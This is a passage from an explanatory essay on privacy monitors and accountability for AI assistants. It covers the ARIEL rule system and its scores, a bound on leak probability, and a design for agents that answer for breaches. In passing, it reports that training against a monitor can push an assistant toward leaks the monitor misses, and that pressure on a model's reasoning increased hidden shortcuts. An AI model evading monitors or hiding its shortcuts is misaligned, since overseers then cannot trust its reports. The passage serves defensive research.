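| Find comparable decisions | The two differ only in the type of data | Fixed rule |
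| Assign levels | Clinic visit at 5, illness at 6 | Learned judgement |
| Apply the two rules | 6 is above 5, so the refusal carries over | Fixed rule, open to proof |
| Count the decisions | One against sharing and none for, so ARIEL withholds | Fixed rule, open to proof |

An engineer could prove that ARIEL never shares anything when only refusals carry over. The proof would not cover the first step, in which the model has to classify her remark as a refusal and determine that it covers explaining delays. Flemings and colleagues did not have to test this step, because their data came from surveys in which people explicitly approved or refused each flow.

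The counting rule suits preferences better than promises. Suppose the employee has refused to let the manager hear about the clinic. She has also let the assistant explain one delay to a less trusted colleague by mentioning her illness, and another to the manager by mentioning an operation, which is more sensitive than the illness. Both approvals carry over to telling the manager about the illness, and ARIEL shares it because they outnumber the refusal two to one. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could ask the user whenever earlier decisions conflict, and it should do so by default for confidences.

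ARIEL did better than a language model that was simply given the user's past decisions. With GPT-5 on requests about student data, its F1 score for approved requests was 84.8, against 74.0 for the language model alone. But ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and passed the rest to the user. On those 1,603, the language model alone scored 82.0, so about three quarters of the improvement came from passing the harder requests to the user, and the rest came from the rules. Identifying which requests to pass on is still useful, and language models do it poorly. When GPT-5 was allowed to leave requests undecided, it did so for only 59 of the 3,020.

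Flemings and colleagues also examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes on another dataset and found that none came from the fixed rules. In ten, the language model had put the levels in the wrong order, in five it had assigned something to the wrong level, and in the other five users had contradicted their own earlier decisions.

The same holds for any monitor that protects confidences. A leak requires at least one of three failures, so

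$$P(\text{leak}) \le P(\text{confidence missed}) + P(\text{reply misread}) + P(\text{rule misapplied})$$

A proof makes the last term zero and leaves the other two unchanged. If the monitor misses 2 percent of confidences and misreads 5 percent of revealing replies as harmless, up to 7 percent of confidences can still leak. *SoK* (2026) describes a monitor, TemporalGuard, that must turn chat messages into basic statements before checking its temporal rules. It could miss a confidence in that step.

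Even those two rates may not hold if developers train the assistant against the monitor. Training would not penalize replies that reveal the illness in wording the monitor misclassifies, so those replies may become more common. In Google's test run, pressure on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect, increasing how often the model took shortcuts without mentioning them.

A monitor of this kind still improves on leaving everything to the learned model. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), for example, a language model lists the information flows and judges each one within a single prompt. All three terms are then nonzero, and it is harder to tell which failure caused a leak.

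### Answering for a breach

Some leaks will happen anyway, so it matters what the assistant can do afterwards. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need in order to answer to others for its conduct. In the three phases they adopt from research on public administration, the agent gives an account of what it did, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgement and may choose a remedy.

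In their example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because it met an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norms allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed its norms correctly, but its answer shows the operator that one of them is wrong, so the operator changes the threshold to one hour.

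To give such answers, an agent has to record what it believed at each decision, which options it considered, and why it chose as it did. Suppose the assistant reveals the illness because it missed the significance of a whisper. Its record would show that it had marked *confided* as false and that $r_1$ then required it to tell. If the employee asked what would have happened had it marked *confided* as true, the theorem prover could derive the exact answer, that $r_2$ would have forbidden telling. This would show that the fault was in the learned step. A language model's own explanation would be weaker evidence, since its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

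Cranefield and Oren set aside the question of who is responsible, because logicians have studied it at length. Several parts of the emotion and blame logics would fit their design:

- The definition of reproach by Guiraud and colleagues could tell the assistant who is likely to demand an account, and over what.
- The operators of Lorini, Longin and Mayor separate what an agent knew before it chose from what it learned later, so the record could show whether the assistant had an excuse.
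- The power-to-prevent operator gives "could you have avoided this?" a precise meaning.
- The definition of an apology specifies what the assistant has to express, and to whom.

The coping rules of Turrini and colleagues would do harm here, because an agent that comes to believe its own excuse would give a sincere but false account. Their logic also lacks a rule for repair. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies: putting things right, compensation, sanctions, and measures to prevent a repetition. Nothing can make the manager forget, so the employee would probably care most about preventing a repetition.

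The account can itself break the confidence, because anyone who reads the record to find out why the assistant leaked the information will also learn about the illness. Cranefield and Oren note that an agent's records may raise privacy problems when the agent works for several parties at once. The assistant could give its full account to the employee alone and tell others only that it failed to recognise a confidence.

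Remedies can also cause trouble. In the earthquake example, the operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance, and a few days later several of them break down. In the office example, the obvious remedy after a leak is a rule that the assistant must keep all health information secret. If the employee collapsed at her desk again, that rule would stop the assistant from telling the ambulance crew what is wrong with her.
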